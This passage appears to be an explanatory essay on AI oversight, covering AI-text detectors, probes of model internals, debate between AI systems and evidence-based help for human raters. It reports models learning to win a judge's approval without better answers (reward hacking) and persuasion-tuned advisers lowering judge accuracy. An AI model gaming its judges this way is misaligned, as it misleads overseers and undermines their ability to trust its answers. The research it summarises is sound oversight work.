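Like a human judge, a detector needs a threshold for calling a text AI-written. A stricter threshold flags fewer human texts by mistake but misses more AI texts. Jabarian and Imas therefore suggest fixing the highest acceptable false positive rate first, then comparing how much AI text each detector finds. Of the detectors they tested, only Pangram could keep false positives to 0.5% without missing many AI passages.

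Even at that rate, if only 1% of texts are AI-written and the detector finds them all, one accusation in three will be false.

Authorship detectors don't solve the rater's problem of judging whether an answer is correct, because an AI can write both correct and incorrect answers. Developers can train these detectors because they can generate as many labelled AI texts as they like, but they can't label answers as correct or incorrect when nobody can verify them.

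General-purpose language models can also judge whether a text is human or AI writing, but their answers don't always reflect the information in their internal activity. Laubrock studied six small open models with "probes", simple classifiers trained on that activity. The probes separated human from AI writing well, with a median d' (where 0 is chance) of 1.35 for chat messages, 2.66 for newspaper passages and 3.70 for textbook summaries. The models' own answers were often close to chance or below it. After tuning, one model had a d' of −1.01 on the newspaper passages.

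Tuning the models as assistants lowered d' by 0.34 on average, but it improved performance on a different task, judging whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Several base models did this badly, even though probes of their internal activity could distinguish true statements from false ones, and tuning corrected their answers. Training can therefore make a model's answers match what its internal activity represents more or less closely. A probe doesn't rely on the model's answers, but someone must train it on labelled examples.

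Larger and newer models do much better on some authorship tests. In a study by Yuan and colleagues, eight models from 2026 averaged 93.7% accuracy, compared with 52.0% for the two oldest models tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 99.2%. Most of the AI texts in that study were 150 to 300 words long, and the models were not prompted to disguise their style. Laubrock's chats were far shorter, and many were written to imitate a particular student.

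On those chats, even GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 recognised at most 7% and 14% of their own messages. Opus's confidence ratings still ranked AI messages above human ones fairly well, with an area under the curve of 0.69 to 0.90 depending on the prompt. The problem was therefore mostly that its threshold for answering "AI" was too high, and lowering it could partly correct this.

### Debates between AI systems

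Another approach uses AI to help people judge. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Researchers hope a debater can expose a false claim more easily than its opponent can defend it. They usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for one answer, and that answer is wrong half the time.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had an early success in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their judges answered questions about stories they couldn't read, with help from models that could read them. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested people with opposing views on COVID-19. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about scientific and technological developments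 that few of them would know about.

| Study | With one adviser | With a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 78%, compared with 60% unaided | 88%, compared with 60% unaided |
| Rahman and colleagues | Fell from 61.4% to 60.0% | Rose from 63.2% to 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | Fell from 51.3% to 48.8% | Rose from 41.3% to 57.6% |

In Khan's study, debaters could quote the story and software marked which quotations were genuine, so a judge who couldn't read the story could still rely on those passages. The result shows that debate can bring out useful evidence, but not that it works as well when a judge can't verify any of it.

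Khan and colleagues also selected the arguments most likely to persuade an AI judge. More persuasive arguments made the judge less accurate when it heard from a single adviser but more accurate in debates, apparently because persuasion helped the debater arguing for the right answer more than the opponent. A developer who rewards a lone adviser for winning approval may therefore make oversight worse.

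Rahman's results show how a single adviser can do harm overall even if people follow it more often when it is right. When the adviser contradicted them, 74.7% of people who were wrong changed to the right answer, and 50.7% of people who were right changed to the wrong one. But people had started out right more often than wrong, so the advice corrected about 62 judgements and introduced about 71 errors.

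A single adviser also left people badly calibrated. Their Brier score, which measures how far stated probabilities fall from the truth (lower is better), was 0.335, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%. Debate lowered the score to 0.231, slightly better than always saying 50%.

The gain in Carro and colleagues' study is less certain than it looks. The debate group started well below chance, perhaps partly through bad luck, which left more room for improvement. The improvement was statistically significant, but the group's percentages correspond to 92 people. The 95% interval for its final accuracy runs from about 47% to 67%, so the judges may still have been close to chance.

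When Carro and colleagues combined people's verdicts after a debate, giving more weight to confident ones, the groups were right 65.3% of the time. This was the highest accuracy in the experiment, but there were too few groups to show that the method is more accurate than a single judge. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before people talked to each other and 62.2% afterwards.

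Confidence was a better guide to accuracy among people who had read debates than among untrained authorship judges. In pooled data from the debate readers, accuracy was 61.3% overall and 75.0% for judgements with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 27.6% of judgements were that confident, so overseers would need another way to settle the rest.

Weaker AI judges benefited less reliably from reading debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could be due to chance. In panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies, a judge in the minority was more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one. The opposite was true in panels of different models.

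A single critique may work about as well as a full debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested whether an AI critic helps a weaker AI judge on tasks with verifiable answers. According to the accompanying article, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, most of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and further rounds of rebuttal made almost no difference. For the criticism to help, the critic has to be better than the judge at recognising right answers, and the judge has to treat the criticism as a reason to check instead of just believing it.

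These conditions bring back the original difficulty, because testing whether a critic is better than the judge requires some known answers. Critics can also learn to exploit a judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained models through debates before a weaker AI judge. Its researchers think that, unless restricted, models will learn to win the judge's approval without giving better answers. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this in their experiments, but a short message may leave too little room to explain a subtle error.

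### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues' work suggests that what an assistant shows people matters as much as how accurate it is. They first let their AI rater decide the sentences it was confident about and gave the other 280 of the 1,918 sentences to people. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while the human raters' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Splitting the work this way raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%, from 87.7% for the AI alone.

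In further experiments, different groups of raters saw different parts of the AI's research. The most helpful version included only search results and quotations from the pages the AI had found. Raters who saw this version were 73.3% accurate on the 280 sentences, compared with 69.3% for raters without help.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
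|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and the AI's verdicts | 86% | Clearly lower than without help |

The fullest version helped people most when the AI was right but misled them when the AI was wrong, so it brought no clear overall gain. Seeing two opposing sets of evidence, reasoning and verdicts, as in a one-round debate, neither helped nor harmed. This differs from the results of the three debate studies, perhaps because these raters could already look things up themselves.

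By the later round, raters had become more accurate without help, and showing them evidence (search results and quotations) no longer improved their accuracy. Help that included the AI's verdict and confidence made them significantly less accurate than no help at all. An assistant that helps beginners may therefore need to change as they gain experience.

Combining the AI's confident verdicts with majority votes from people who had seen only the evidence gave the best result, 91.3%. Judging by the published percentages, the AI was wrong about roughly 125 of the sentences on which it was confident, and these mistakes made up about three-quarters of the remaining errors. Better help for raters could not have prevented them, because no person checked those sentences.
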